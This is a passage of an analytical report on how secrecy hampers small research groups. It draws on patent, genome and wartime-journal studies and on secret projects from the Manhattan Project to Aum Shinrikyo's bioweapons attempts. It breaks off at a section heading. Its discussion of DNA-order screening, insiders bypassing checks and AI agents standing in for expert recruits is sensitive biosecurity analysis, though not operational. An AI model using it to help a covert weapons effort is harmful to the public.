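AI can already do some of the practical work of experiments by controlling robots. Chan and colleagues describe three experiments in which a small OpenAI model wrote scripts that made a robot assemble DNA correctly. Another system, BioMARS, used AI agents and a two-armed robot to grow cells about as well as people do by hand. Growing cells is one of the skills that the novices in the Boston trial spent weeks learning.

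AutoDNA, which scientists at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in *Nature* in 2026, uses AI agents to turn plain requests into molecular biology experiments and coordinate the instruments that carry them out. But Turner (2026) points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, restocked supplies, stepped in when equipment failed and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not cells or animals, and they provide no evidence about what a novice could do with the system.

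Users of such a laboratory therefore need less practical skill, but its staff still need plenty. A small group that built its own would have to find people who could set up and repair the machines. If it paid to use someone else's laboratory, it would benefit from the skill of the staff there without having to hire them.

How well this works depends on whether the laboratory work can be separated from the thinking. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) studied a related question with a computer simulation. They represented a research strategy as a set of yes-or-no choices, some of which AI could help with, and varied how much the choices depended on one another. AI that gave every team the same advice helped only when the choices it advised on were nearly independent of the rest and teams used it in moderation. Advice fitted to each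 team's situation helped in a wider range of conditions.

The simulation models communities of researchers, so it is only indirect evidence about one group and its contractor. But the same difficulty arises when a group buys experiments. A standard measurement is easy to outsource because the group can specify it in advance. In original research, an odd colour or unexpected smell may be the first sign of something new, and a contractor who is paid to follow instructions may not mention it.

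Contractors can also refuse a customer. The most developed checks are on orders for synthetic DNA. Chan and colleagues consider DNA synthesis a natural control point because it turns a design on a computer into a physical molecule. Many large suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to compare orders with known dangerous sequences and to check who their customers are. Chan and colleagues warn that comparing sequences will become less reliable as AI produces more unfamiliar designs, which makes customer checks more important. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists a report in *Science* that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, to "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts. Common standards for contract and cloud laboratories are less developed.

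These checks affect some groups much more than others. An individual without a professional address has to convince strangers that an order is legitimate. Someone who already works in a laboratory has equipment and coworkers close by. Chan and colleagues think such insiders pose a distinct risk because they can bypass many checks. A well-funded organisation could hire trained people and set up its own laboratory, but would still depend on outside suppliers. A poor state can run public laboratories and write its own rules for them, but it may have to import instruments, and foreign governments can block the sale.

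## How secrecy slows research

A team of ten may have a capable model, a laboratory and the right materials, but if it keeps its work secret, it loses things that researchers normally get from one another at little or no cost. Secrecy has five main disadvantages, and how serious each one is depends on the size of the group.

| Cost of secrecy | Team of ten or fewer | Large organisation or state |
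|---|---|---|
| Errors that outsiders would have caught | Heavy, because few people can check the work | Lighter, if enough of the staff may see it |
| Follow-on ideas that outsiders would have had | Heavy, if the project needs a series of advances | Lighter, because its own staff can explore more of them |
| Duplicated work | Moderate, mostly repeating failures that nobody published | Heavy, if its own teams can't compare notes |
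| Harder recruitment | Light if the founders have every skill they need, otherwise severe | Heavy, because it has to keep hiring |
| Compartmentalisation | Almost none | Heavy |

Nobody has measured all five together, so these ratings are rough judgements.

### Errors that nobody catches

Suppose a result contains a flaw, and each person who reviews it has a probability q of noticing. If the reviewers work independently, the chance that the flaw survives k of them is

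(1 − q)ᵏ

The chance q that a reviewer catches a given flaw is unknown and must vary with the field and the kind of mistake. If q is 0.3, a flaw has a 34% chance of surviving three reviewers and a 3% chance of surviving ten. A published result that interests people can easily get ten careful readers. In a secret team of four, at most three people can check the fourth's work.

The damage grows when results build on one another. If each of five steps is 90% likely to be right, independently of the others, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59%. For ten steps it is 35%. Review improves these odds if the group corrects every flaw that a reviewer finds:

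| Reviewers per step | Chance that a flaw survives review | Chance that all five steps end up right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 59% |
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 34% | 84% |
| 10 | 3% | 99% |

These figures are probably too optimistic for a small team, because people who have worked together for a year tend to overlook the same things. Suppose nobody in the group can notice a fifth of the flaws, because everyone shares the assumptions behind them. If each reviewer still catches 30% of all flaws, they must catch 37.5% of the rest. The chance that a flaw survives ten such reviewers is then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.625¹⁰, or about 21%, instead of 3%. Adding more colleagues who share those assumptions could never bring it below 20%, though adding one outsider who doesn't share them might.

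In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2016) suggests that outsiders may help AI laboratories more with making a system safe than with making it capable. Developers get plenty of objective feedback about what their system can do, but they can more easily deceive themselves about whether it is safe.

His reasoning applies to other research too. A chemist whose reaction produces nothing learns of the mistake without a referee, but a mathematician may learn of one only when a referee asks a question. This happened to Andrew Wiles after he had worked in secret for years on Fermat's Last Theorem. Secret groups should therefore do best where an experiment or a computer-checked proof can settle each step, and worst in long chains of untested theory. AI reviewers could help with the theory if they don't tend to miss the same mistakes as the group.

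### Losing access to other people's results

The First World War is unusually good evidence of what happens when scientists can't read one another's work. From 1914, scientists in the Allied countries lost contact with those in Germany and the other Central Powers, and after the war they boycotted them until 1926. Before the war, a German chemistry journal reached Harvard's library about 26 days after publication, but in 1917 it took about 500 days. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

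*Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) measured the effects using papers from 160 leading journals and worldwide lists of university professors. Citations to recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home. Citations to enemy research from before the war didn't fall in this way, which suggests that scientists didn't know about the newer work, rather than that they refused to cite the enemy out of patriotism.

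To see how this affected scientists' output, Iaria and colleagues compared fields that had relied on leading research from the other camp with fields that had relied on research from home. American biochemists, for example, had relied on foreign work more than American biologists had, and after 1914 their output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Across all fields, scientists who had relied on the other camp also produced less research worthy of a Nobel Prize nomination and introduced fewer new scientific terms, and fewer terms that later appeared in patents.

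Losing the very best papers did the most harm. Scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those who had relied on the top 3% or 5%. In absolute terms, output also fell 5 to 15 times as much among the more productive half of scientists as among the less productive half. An isolated group with exceptional members would therefore waste much of their ability.

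War disrupts research in many other ways, but Iaria and colleagues found little sign that these explain the result. They controlled for shocks that hit a whole field within one camp. Scientists who had relied on foreign work did not die at higher rates than others. The result also held when they excluded chemists, who were the most involved in weapons work.

The war cut these scientists off from journals, so their losses overstate the harm to a group that publishes nothing but can still download new papers the day they appear. The war also stopped people from meeting, and a secretive group loses some of that contact too. Bostrom points out that staff and interns carry ideas between laboratories. Researchers also tell each other about unpublished results, and someone who never offers anything in return will probably hear less. The wartime figures combine the loss of journals with the loss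 of conversation, so it is unclear how much of the 30% would remain for a group that could still read.

Reading also takes skill and time. Bostrom mentions that some firms do original research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the ability to keep up with a field and use what others find. Iaria and colleagues think the main difficulty with access today is finding the important work among the millions of papers that appear every year. A team of three may still miss the paper it needs, even with full access to the literature.

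### Ideas that outsiders would have had

When researchers publish a result, others can build on it, and the researchers can then use what those people find. Economists have tried to measure how much of this follow-on work disappears when someone restricts access.

American patent law provides the closest case to real secrecy. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could order inventors to keep an invention secret if disclosing it might harm national defence. A year later, the law changed so that anyone who disobeyed risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. During the war, officials issued about 11,200 orders, on roughly one in 25 patent applications, for inventions as varied as radar and synthetic materials. In November 1945, they lifted nearly all the remaining orders at once. Fewer than 800 stayed in force, and most of those concerned nuclear energy.

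In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) used this sudden end to study the effect of longer secrecy. An invention from 1940 could have been secret for five years, but one from 1945 for only a few months. He compared secret patents with others from the same year and technical class, and tracked how the difference changed over the war. Among inventors who were not contractors in the government's wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive a later citation than those filed in 1940. Patents only began to list citations in 1947, so Gross also measured how often later patents used new technical words from the secret ones, and found similar results.

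The loss seems to have been temporary. The gap was clearest in patents that others filed three or four years after the secret invention, and it later faded. Gross interprets this as a missing generation of follow-on inventions, after which inventors returned to the neglected ideas.

Most of this loss fell on outsiders. Gross found no such effect on how often inventors cited their own earlier patents, so there is no sign that longer secrecy stopped them from building on their own work. But firms that received many orders moved their patenting into other technical areas, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. An order also withheld the patent, and with it the exclusive right to profit from the invention, so a group that never meant to sell anything would not have this reason to leave a field.

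Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied a much milder restriction. Celera, a company, competed with a public project to sequence the human genome. From 2001, Celera restricted the use of 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research, but companies had to negotiate a licence to develop products from them. The restriction on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it, in 2002 or 2003.

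By 2009, researchers had published an average of 1.2 papers on each of Celera's genes, compared with 2.1 on each of the other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. Part of this gap arose because the public project had prioritized genes known to be medically important. After allowing for this, Williams estimated that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

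She also compared the Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. Several years later, scientists still knew less about the 2003 genes. Her data are consistent with the extra year of restriction causing the permanent loss of a year's research.

In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) studied what happened when DuPont eased restrictions on its patented methods of engineering laboratory mice, Cre-lox and Onco. Academics who wanted to use such mice had often needed an expensive licence and had to report their progress to the company every year. Agreements that DuPont signed with the US National Institutes of Health in 1998 and 1999 reduced these requirements to a one-page form and a small fee. Murray and colleagues linked 2,171 engineered mice to the papers that first described them. They then compared citations to the papers on mice covered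 by the agreements with citations to those on "knock-out" mice, which were not covered.

According to Williams, an earlier version of the study found that easier access raised citations by 20% to 40%. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016) reports that most of the new citations came from researchers who had not cited the original papers before. The new papers also covered subjects that nobody had previously connected with these mice. A secretive group loses this kind of help, and consulting a few trusted experts can't replace it, because the group doesn't know in advance which stranger will have the useful idea.

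Celera and DuPont made results costly to use without hiding them, so full secrecy would presumably block more follow-on work. But all these studies mainly measure losses to the world, and a secretive group loses only the follow-on ideas it would have used. A group that wants a single weapon loses nothing when nobody applies its method to other questions, but if it still needs several advances, an outsider might have supplied one of them. A group with 10 of a field's 1,000 researchers gives up the help of the other 99%, while a state that employs 600 of them gives up the help of only 40%.

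Restrictions can also attract investment in research that would not otherwise happen. Williams acknowledges that Celera may have entered the race because it expected to sell its data, and that its entry may have sped up the sequencing of the genome. In the mouse case, however, scientists did not create fewer Cre-lox and Onco mice after access became cheaper. Bostrom thinks AI progress would probably speed up if one developer chose to be more open, but he considers it unclear whether forcing every developer to be more open would have the same effect, because it might reduce investment. A group that isn't trying to make money gains nothing from exclusive sales to offset the harm secrecy does to its research.

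### Repeated work and missing recruits

Bostrom expects that AI developers would duplicate less of one another's work if they gave up trade secrecy. When only one group is secretive, outsiders do most of the duplicating, because they can't read its results but it can read theirs. The secretive group still repeats failures that nobody has written up. Suppose one of ten approaches works and each takes two months to test. A group that tries them in random order will spend an average of nine months on failures that a researcher elsewhere might have ruled out in one conversation. If two secret groups have the same aim, each may repeat everything the other has done.

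Secrecy also makes hiring harder. Bostrom observes that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish and speak at conferences, partly because this builds their reputation. He thinks this motive is probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who gain most from showing what they can do. An employer that requires secrecy therefore has to offer something else, such as money, rare equipment or a cause.

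Secrecy makes recruiting difficult for a large programme for as long as it lasts, because it has to replace people who leave. A team of ten friends may never need to hire anyone. But if it lacks an essential skill, it has to find someone who has that skill, accepts the project's aim and will keep quiet. Each person it approaches but doesn't recruit is another outsider who may know that the project exists.

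Secrecy also makes it harder for managers to judge their own staff. According to Bostrom, openness lets a project measure its research against outside standards. A secret group can still compare its results with published ones, but outsiders can't tell it when its most promising idea is mediocre.

### Secrets inside the project

Large projects often keep secrets from their own members, as the Manhattan Project did when it built the first atomic bombs. This compartmentalisation limits what one spy or careless employee can reveal, but it also prevents colleagues from helping one another.

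A project with 100 people contains 4,950 possible pairs of colleagues. If its managers divide them into ten sealed teams of ten, only 450 of those pairs, about 9%, can talk freely. So if solving a problem requires combining what two randomly chosen members know, there is about a 9% chance that they can discuss it. Managers would normally put people with related work in the same team, so the real loss should be smaller. In original research, however, they can't always tell in advance which work is related. A leader who sees everything can pass ideas between teams, but can follow only a limited amount of the work.

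Compartmentalisation also means fewer people review each piece of work. If only three colleagues may see a calculation, a flaw in it is as likely to go unnoticed in a project of 1,000 people as in a team of four. A large institution can therefore lose much of its advantage in catching errors.

Secrecy also slows work with outside firms. Under the wartime patent orders, an inventor who needed help with development or manufacture could petition for permission to disclose the invention. According to a 1942 account that Gross quotes, the inventor had to state the purpose of the disclosure and vouch for the people who would be told.

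A group of ten people can avoid most of these problems by telling each other everything, but any one of them can then leak the whole project.

### How far a closed group can get alone

In a perfectly closed world, where every group has to make all the discoveries itself, large groups have a disproportionate advantage. Bostrom illustrates this with a model that he admits is too simple to be realistic. A project needs k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate r per year. A group of n researchers working for y years then finds all k of them with probability

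(1 − e^(−rny))ᵏ

Suppose that r × y is 0.1, so that one person has about a 10% chance of finding any given idea during the project. The results for different groups are:

| Ideas the group must find itself | One researcher | Ten researchers | A hundred researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 25% | Over 99.9% |
| 5 | 0.0008% | 10% | Over 99.9% |

Ten people are about seven times as likely as one person to succeed at a project that needs one new idea, and about 13,000 times as likely if it needs five. If groups didn't share their ideas, a team of ten would have a 10% chance of finding all five. If other people published four of them, the team's chance would rise to 63%.

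A small group that keeps its own work secret benefits greatly from everyone else's openness. Bostrom similarly argues that if the computing power already existed and only one algorithmic insight were missing, openness would make a small group more likely to develop advanced AI first. But larger groups can read the same papers. In this example, a hundred researchers would almost certainly find the missing insight too, and probably sooner.

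Some critics of secrecy in AI safety research also argue that small closed groups rarely solve a whole field alone, because progress comes from many people who build on one another's work. They say that if the machine-learning experts of 2012 had kept every later advance to themselves, most of the people who have contributed since then could not have entered the field. They also say that Einstein, a patent clerk in 1905, could not have made his discoveries if a few professors had circulated all of theoretical physics in private.

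Claude Shannon worked out most of the central results of information theory by himself at Bell Labs in the 1940s, and few people had expected them. But he could read earlier work, including Ralph Hartley's 1928 paper on measuring information, and engineers needed decades to design codes that came close to the limits he had proved. His case suggests that one person can supply a field's central idea, but many others have to work out how to use it.

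If a low-resource group needs only one result, how much secrecy hinders it depends mostly on how far that result lies beyond the published literature. Suppose the team of ten in Bostrom's model has three colleagues check every step, with the error rates assumed earlier. Its chance of finding what it needs and getting it right is about 61% if one idea is missing from the literature, and about 8% if five are.

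## What secret projects have achieved

Studies of patents, genes and wartime journals can show the harm done by individual kinds of secrecy, but not their combined harm to one project. The best evidence for that is the history of secret projects. The eight below range in size from one mathematician to a wartime industry, and some of the staff numbers are rough.

| Project | People | Time | Result |
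|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | About 125,000 at its peak | 1942–45 | Atomic bombs |
| Soviet biological weapons programme | Tens of thousands at its height | Decades, until the early 1990s | Huge output, with much waste |
| Iraqi biological weapons programme | Probably a few hundred | Mid-1980s to 1991, after a failed start in the 1970s | Some finished weapons, never used |
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme | A small core within a large cult | About 1990–95 | Failure |
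| Nth Country Experiment | Three physicists | 1964–67 | A credible bomb design, never built |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | Three main contributors | About 1970–76 | A major discovery, left unused |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | One mathematician | Seven years, plus one for repairs | A proof |
| MIRI's closed research | A small institute | 2017–20 | Largely abandoned |

### Programmes run by states

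The Manhattan Project is the usual example of secret research that worked. It cost about $2 billion at the time, and most of its staff built or ran the factories that made the bomb material. Goldberg (1995) notes in *Groves and the Scientists* that the scientists at the Los Alamos laboratory designed and made the weapons essentially from scratch in less than three years. He adds that General Leslie Groves, the army engineer in charge, saw their work as crucial but only one of many critical parts of the project.

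Groves wanted strict compartmentalisation, but Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, insisted that his scientists work as an academic community as far as possible. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* credits him with "some success". He set up a weekly colloquium over the objections of military leaders, including Groves, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Innovation Through Teamwork*. Ben Diven, who worked at Los Alamos, recalls that every staff member could come, probably hundreds of people, and that Oppenheimer wanted them to be free to discuss everything.

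Scientists at Los Alamos could therefore check each other's work much as scientists in an open field do. The project had also recruited a large share of the leading physicists in the West, so it lost little by not consulting the rest. A group with few resources could not copy either advantage.

Free discussion also made spying easier. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union, which tested its own in 1949. Nobody knows how much longer the American bomb would have taken under the rules Groves preferred, so the evidence for the colloquium's value is mainly the testimony of people who were there.

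Secrecy seems to have hurt the Soviet biological weapons programme more. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2015) argues that developing such weapons is slow, difficult and expensive, and rarely produces the expected results however much a government invests. According to an International Security Studies Forum roundtable on the book, she argues that secrecy, rigid central planning, shortages and political interference led Soviet staff to focus on following the correct procedures, and sometimes to fake their results.

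In open science, a faked result may be exposed as soon as another laboratory tries to repeat it. A secret programme has to arrange that check itself, and its managers may not want to know the result. The Soviet Union still produced hundreds of tons of one agent, according to the same roundtable, so a state that can tolerate enormous waste may reach its goal despite this weakness.

The American biological programme was also secret, but Ouagrham-Gormley attributes its weakness largely to other causes. It had no unified management, its parts coordinated badly, officials reorganised it repeatedly, and it had low priority. An outsider who saw only the poor results might have blamed secrecy for them.

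Iraq's biological weapons programme is closer to what a poor state might attempt, although Iraq had oil money. The programme made a false start in the 1970s, began again in the mid-1980s, and had filled some bombs and missile warheads by the Gulf War of 1991. Foreign governments learned its extent only in the 1990s, and Iraq admitted in 1995 that the programme was offensive, after years of denying it to United Nations inspectors.

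In an earlier article, also called *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley argues that hiding a programme worsens its organisational problems because secrecy restricts the spread of knowledge. A hidden programme can't advertise for foreign specialists or let its scientists describe their difficulties at a conference. She finds that management and social environment held back small programmes, such as South Africa's, in the same ways as large ones.

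Iraq hid the scale of its weapons work for years. But it was trying to make a kind of weapon that other states had already made, so its partial success is evidence about whether secret projects can reproduce existing technology, not whether they can make radical advances.

### A rich cult without the right skills

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese cult with tens of thousands of followers and assets probably worth hundreds of millions of dollars. This makes it a well-funded non-state organisation, the third row of the working scale. In 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands.

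The cult also tried for years to make biological weapons, but those attempts are not known to have killed anyone. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led a study of both programmes. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that his team interviewed key members of the cult, including some on death row. These interviews make the failure unusually well documented, although members awaiting execution may have had reasons to slant their accounts.

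One problem for Aum Shinrikyo's biological work was a lack of relevant expertise. At the launch of the study, Danzig said that people need "a hands-on feel" for growing bacteria, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had trained in a different branch of biology. The cult's chemists were better suited to their task.

The other problem was how the cult was organised. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, describe a strict hierarchy that made it easy to start and pay for weapons programmes but distorted how members developed and judged them. Once Shoko Asahara, the cult's leader, had approved a project, disciples had good reason not to tell him it wasn't working. The cult also relied on believers, so it had far fewer people to choose from than an employer with the same money would have had.

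Secrecy removed the usual remedy for these problems, asking outsiders. But it did not cause most of them, since a cult that worshipped its leader openly would have had the same trouble correcting him.

Repeated failure did not deter the cult, Bleek writes in *CNS Issue Brief*. He calls its biological programme the most extensive by a non-state group "unearthed to date", and counts only one other known non-state attempt of the same kind, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory, but a later National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish this. If the FBI was right, one person succeeded where a rich cult had failed because he already had an institution's training and equipment.

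### Three physicists with a library

In 1964 the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, which designed nuclear weapons, began the Nth Country Experiment to test whether a country without access to secrets could design them too. It gave the task to two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, and a third joined in 1965. The National Security Archive (2025), which has published declassified records of the experiment, reports that it took three years and about three person-years of work.

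The laboratory isolated the physicists from its own experts. They could use only public sources and unclassified technical help, and could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody's reaction would give away an answer. They did not learn whether their design would work until after their final briefing at the laboratory, when James Frank, a veteran designer, told them that it "would have made a pretty impressive bang".

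They had therefore gone three years without anyone telling them whether they were right. In the simple model of unreviewed steps, a long chain of reasoning should usually fail under those conditions. Theirs may have held up because they were working in physics, where they could check it in other ways, such as running calculations on the laboratory's computers and comparing their work with published results.

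Those published results also limit what the experiment can show. The physicists were replicating an advance, and they pointed out two advantages they had over the Manhattan Project's scientists. They knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read twenty years of literature that hadn't existed during the war. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because the laboratory selected its staff strictly and these three were in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates.

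The three designers also built nothing, and a weapon would have needed the budget of a state. The laboratory estimated that facilities to make the bomb material would cost about $60 million, or very roughly $600 million in today's money, plus $10 million a year for fuel and the salaries of several hundred people.

Working alone may also have affected their choices. They chose a harder design partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers at the laboratory called this a logical choice for a scientist, but noted that a government might care more about quick results.

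### A discovery that GCHQ did not use

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which armed forces delivered at great expense. Public-key cryptography removes this need. In the version Clifford Cocks devised at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, the recipient multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product. Anyone can use the product to encode a message, but decoding the message requires the primes.

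The method relies on the fact that multiplying two primes is much easier than recovering them from their product. A person can multiply 61 by 53 in a minute and get 3,233, but finding the two primes from 3,233 takes longer. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply them easily, but no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer recover them in a reasonable time.

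*The history of Non-Secret Encryption* is James Ellis's first-hand account of the discovery. Like everyone else, he had assumed that secret communication was impossible without a shared secret. He changed his mind after reading a wartime report from Bell Telephone, which described a telephone on which the listener adds noise to the line and then subtracts it, so that an eavesdropper hears only the noise. Ellis proved that something similar was possible in principle for written codes, and circulated the proof inside the agency in January 1970.

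For more than three years, nobody could make it practical. Then Cocks joined GCHQ after leaving a doctorate in number theory, and his mentor told him about the problem. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he recalls working out the basis of a solution at home that evening, within six weeks of starting the job. He thinks it helped that he didn't know how many people had already tried. His colleague Malcolm Williamson found two more methods, one of them within months.

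Cocks described his method in an internal note in November 1973. Less than three and a half years later, in April 1977, three researchers at MIT, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, published essentially the same method. The gap was even shorter for Williamson's second method. He wrote it up in August 1976, some time after thinking of it, and Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published it that November.

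GCHQ's secrecy does not seem to have made discovering public-key cryptography much harder. Ellis explains that professional cryptographers work in closed communities large enough to check one another's work. Cocks found GCHQ more collaborative than a university. He says academics rarely admit in a seminar that they have half an idea and can't make it work, but his colleagues wanted the solution and didn't mind whose it was. The discovery needed no equipment and only a few people, who could all read the open literature.

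Secrecy did more damage after the discovery. Schneier (1998), in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that GCHQ found the mathematics without understanding why it mattered. Armies distribute keys down a chain of command and have little reason to send secret messages to strangers, so GCHQ missed the uses that outsiders saw for businesses and private citizens. It also missed digital signatures, which outsiders thought of as a way for people to prove that a message came from them.

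GCHQ neglected Cocks's method partly because it judged the method too expensive to use, and Cocks thinks this was correct given the computers of the time. Still, he only learned that others had found the method when he happened to read about it in *Scientific American*. He later pushed for closer links between intelligence agencies and universities because insiders had too little time to keep up with new theory.

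### One mathematician in his attic

Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat wrote it in the margin of a book in about 1637, and nobody could prove it for more than 350 years. In 1986 Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from a conjecture about elliptic curves, a subject in which Andrew Wiles was an expert. Wiles gave up his other research and worked on the conjecture at home for seven years, and for most of that time he told only his wife.

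He practised output secrecy but could still learn from other researchers. In 1991, when he was stuck, he went to a conference and heard about a recent method that seemed to fit his problem. Had he been isolated as well, he might have spent years longer on the failing approach.

Early in 1993 Andrew Wiles confided his work on Fermat's Last Theorem to one colleague at Princeton, Nick Katz, who spent weeks going through part of the argument with him and found nothing seriously wrong. Wiles announced the proof that June. Katz became one of the referees, and as he read the manuscript line by line, he asked about a step in the part they had already gone through together, which Wiles could not justify.

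Wiles needed another year to repair his proof, this time with help from his former student Richard Taylor. The final version avoided the gap by combining the newer method with the approach he had dropped in 1991.

It is hard to say whether secrecy slowed Wiles down overall. A referee in 1991 might have saved him a painful year. But he wanted to work without distraction, and publishing a partial proof would have invited rivals to finish it. He could take the risk because Princeton was paying him a professor's salary.

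### MIRI's closed research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small organisation in California that studied how to make advanced AI safe. In 2017 it began looking for what *2018 update* (Soares, 2018) called "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". It wanted a way to build AI that people could understand from the start, as an alternative to the standard method of training. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, feared that publishing the work could speed up the development of dangerous AI.

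He therefore announced that MIRI would keep most results internal unless somebody decided to release them, usually because of a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* quotes Jack Clark, then policy director of OpenAI, who thought the step useful if only because it would provide data about its consequences.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Progress was too slow given how soon they expected advanced AI. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, but that covered all of its work, including published research and moving staff during the pandemic.

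Soares did not know whether the fault lay in how they did the work, the difficulty of the subject or the theory. He did not mention secrecy as a cause.

Money and recruitment don't seem to have been the main obstacles. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reports that by May 2019 the institute had added three research staff since its 2017 fundraiser, and thought it would most likely reach six to eight hires by the end of the year. Donors gave it more than $6 million in 2020. The project may have been too hard for anyone.

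But working in secret made it harder for MIRI to evaluate its own results. Soares admitted at the start that they had to be judged mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations. MIRI had no test comparable to checking a proof or attacking a code. It had to decide whether its own researchers had become less confused, and it had given up the outside critics who might have disagreed.

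### Ideas, practice and institutions

These cases suggest that small secret groups can succeed when the main obstacle is working out an idea, but tend to fail when it is practical work. GCHQ's mathematicians, Wiles and the Nth Country physicists needed little more than time, books and, in the physicists' case, a computer. Aum's biologists had money and laboratories but lacked the skill to use them. The states that got biological weapons or a nuclear bomb had hundreds or thousands of people to work through the practical problems.

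Two cases don't fit this pattern well. MIRI worked on ideas and failed, which suggests that a group also needs a reliable way to test its ideas without outside help. Aum's chemists did practical work and killed people, so a non-state group can succeed at practical work if its members have the right training and others have already shown what to do.

Institutional support, rather than the field, may explain which groups succeeded. All the successful small groups had a rich institution behind them: Wiles had Princeton, Cocks had GCHQ, and the three physicists had a weapons laboratory that selected them, paid them and ran their calculations. Aum and MIRI had money but no such institution, and they failed at what they most wanted to do. There are too few cases to separate the effect of the field from that of the institution.

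The list contains even fewer radical advances by small groups. Aum and the Nth Country physicists were replicating known results. Wiles's proof was new and gave number theorists methods they still use, but it changed little outside mathematics. The clearest example is public-key cryptography, which a few people discovered in secret. It made possible something nobody could do before, and it mattered to the wider world. Its discoverers worked for a state, however, and their employer found no use for it.

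### The cases nobody hears about

All eight projects are on the list because somebody eventually talked, got caught or published. Some successes and many failures must still be secret.

Selective disclosure can make secret projects look more or less successful than they are. In mathematics, people who succeed usually want credit, while those who fail have nothing to announce. The record includes Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but not the many people who must have spent years on it and published nothing. Suppose that 100 small groups work in secret and 20 succeed. If half the successes and one in forty of the failures become public, the record will contain ten successes and two failures, a success rate of 83% instead of the true 20%.

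Police and inspectors may uncover failed weapons projects more often than successful ones. If a quarter of 80 failures and a tenth of 20 successes become public, the public record will contain 20 failures and two successes, a success rate of 9%. The true rate is 20% in both examples.

A group's aims also affect how visible its success is. A terrorist group that made and used a new weapon would be hard to miss, so the absence of such attacks is real but inconclusive evidence that few groups have succeeded. A group could be waiting, or could have caused an outbreak that doctors mistook for a natural one. A state that wants a weapon in reserve, or an agency that reads other people's messages, has strong reasons never to reveal its success.

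Ellis wrote that cryptographers' secrets normally come out only when nobody can gain more by keeping them. GCHQ's discovery of public-key cryptography came out in 1997, 24 years after Cocks's solution, partly because he was about to give a public talk on a related subject and expected awkward questions. Schneier notes that the US National Security Agency had sometimes claimed to have discovered it even earlier, and that nobody outside the agency could tell whether this was true.

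Open researchers caught up with Cocks within three or four years, but another case in cryptography suggests that secrets can last much longer. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that he and his colleagues had known about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking codes, by 1974. They had kept quiet after discussions with the National Security Agency. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the technique in open research at the end of the 1980s, about fifteen years after IBM. Judging how long secrets last from public-key cryptography alone could therefore mislead historians.

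Cocks doubts that agencies are hiding great theorems. He says GCHQ cares about applications and wouldn't keep a solution to the Riemann hypothesis secret. He is in a good position to know about GCHQ, but not about every other agency or company.

None of the eight groups had modern AI. Wiles had no proof checker that could have found his gap before he announced the result, and Aum's biologists had no model to consult when an experiment failed. Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* discusses whether AI will make bioweapons much easier to develop or whether human expertise will remain the main bottleneck. Her historical cases show which skills the programmes lacked, but they all date from a time when programmes could fill those gaps only by recruiting or training experts.

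## Whether AI makes secret research easier

Before modern AI, a secret project that lacked a critic or a specialist had to recruit one, and every recruit was another person who might reveal the work. AI agents can do part of a recruit's job by criticising drafts, supplying expertise the group lacks and taking over tasks that would otherwise need more staff. How much this helps depends largely on how well the agents find mistakes, because a closed group has few other ways to learn that it is wrong.

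### Checking a proof without a referee

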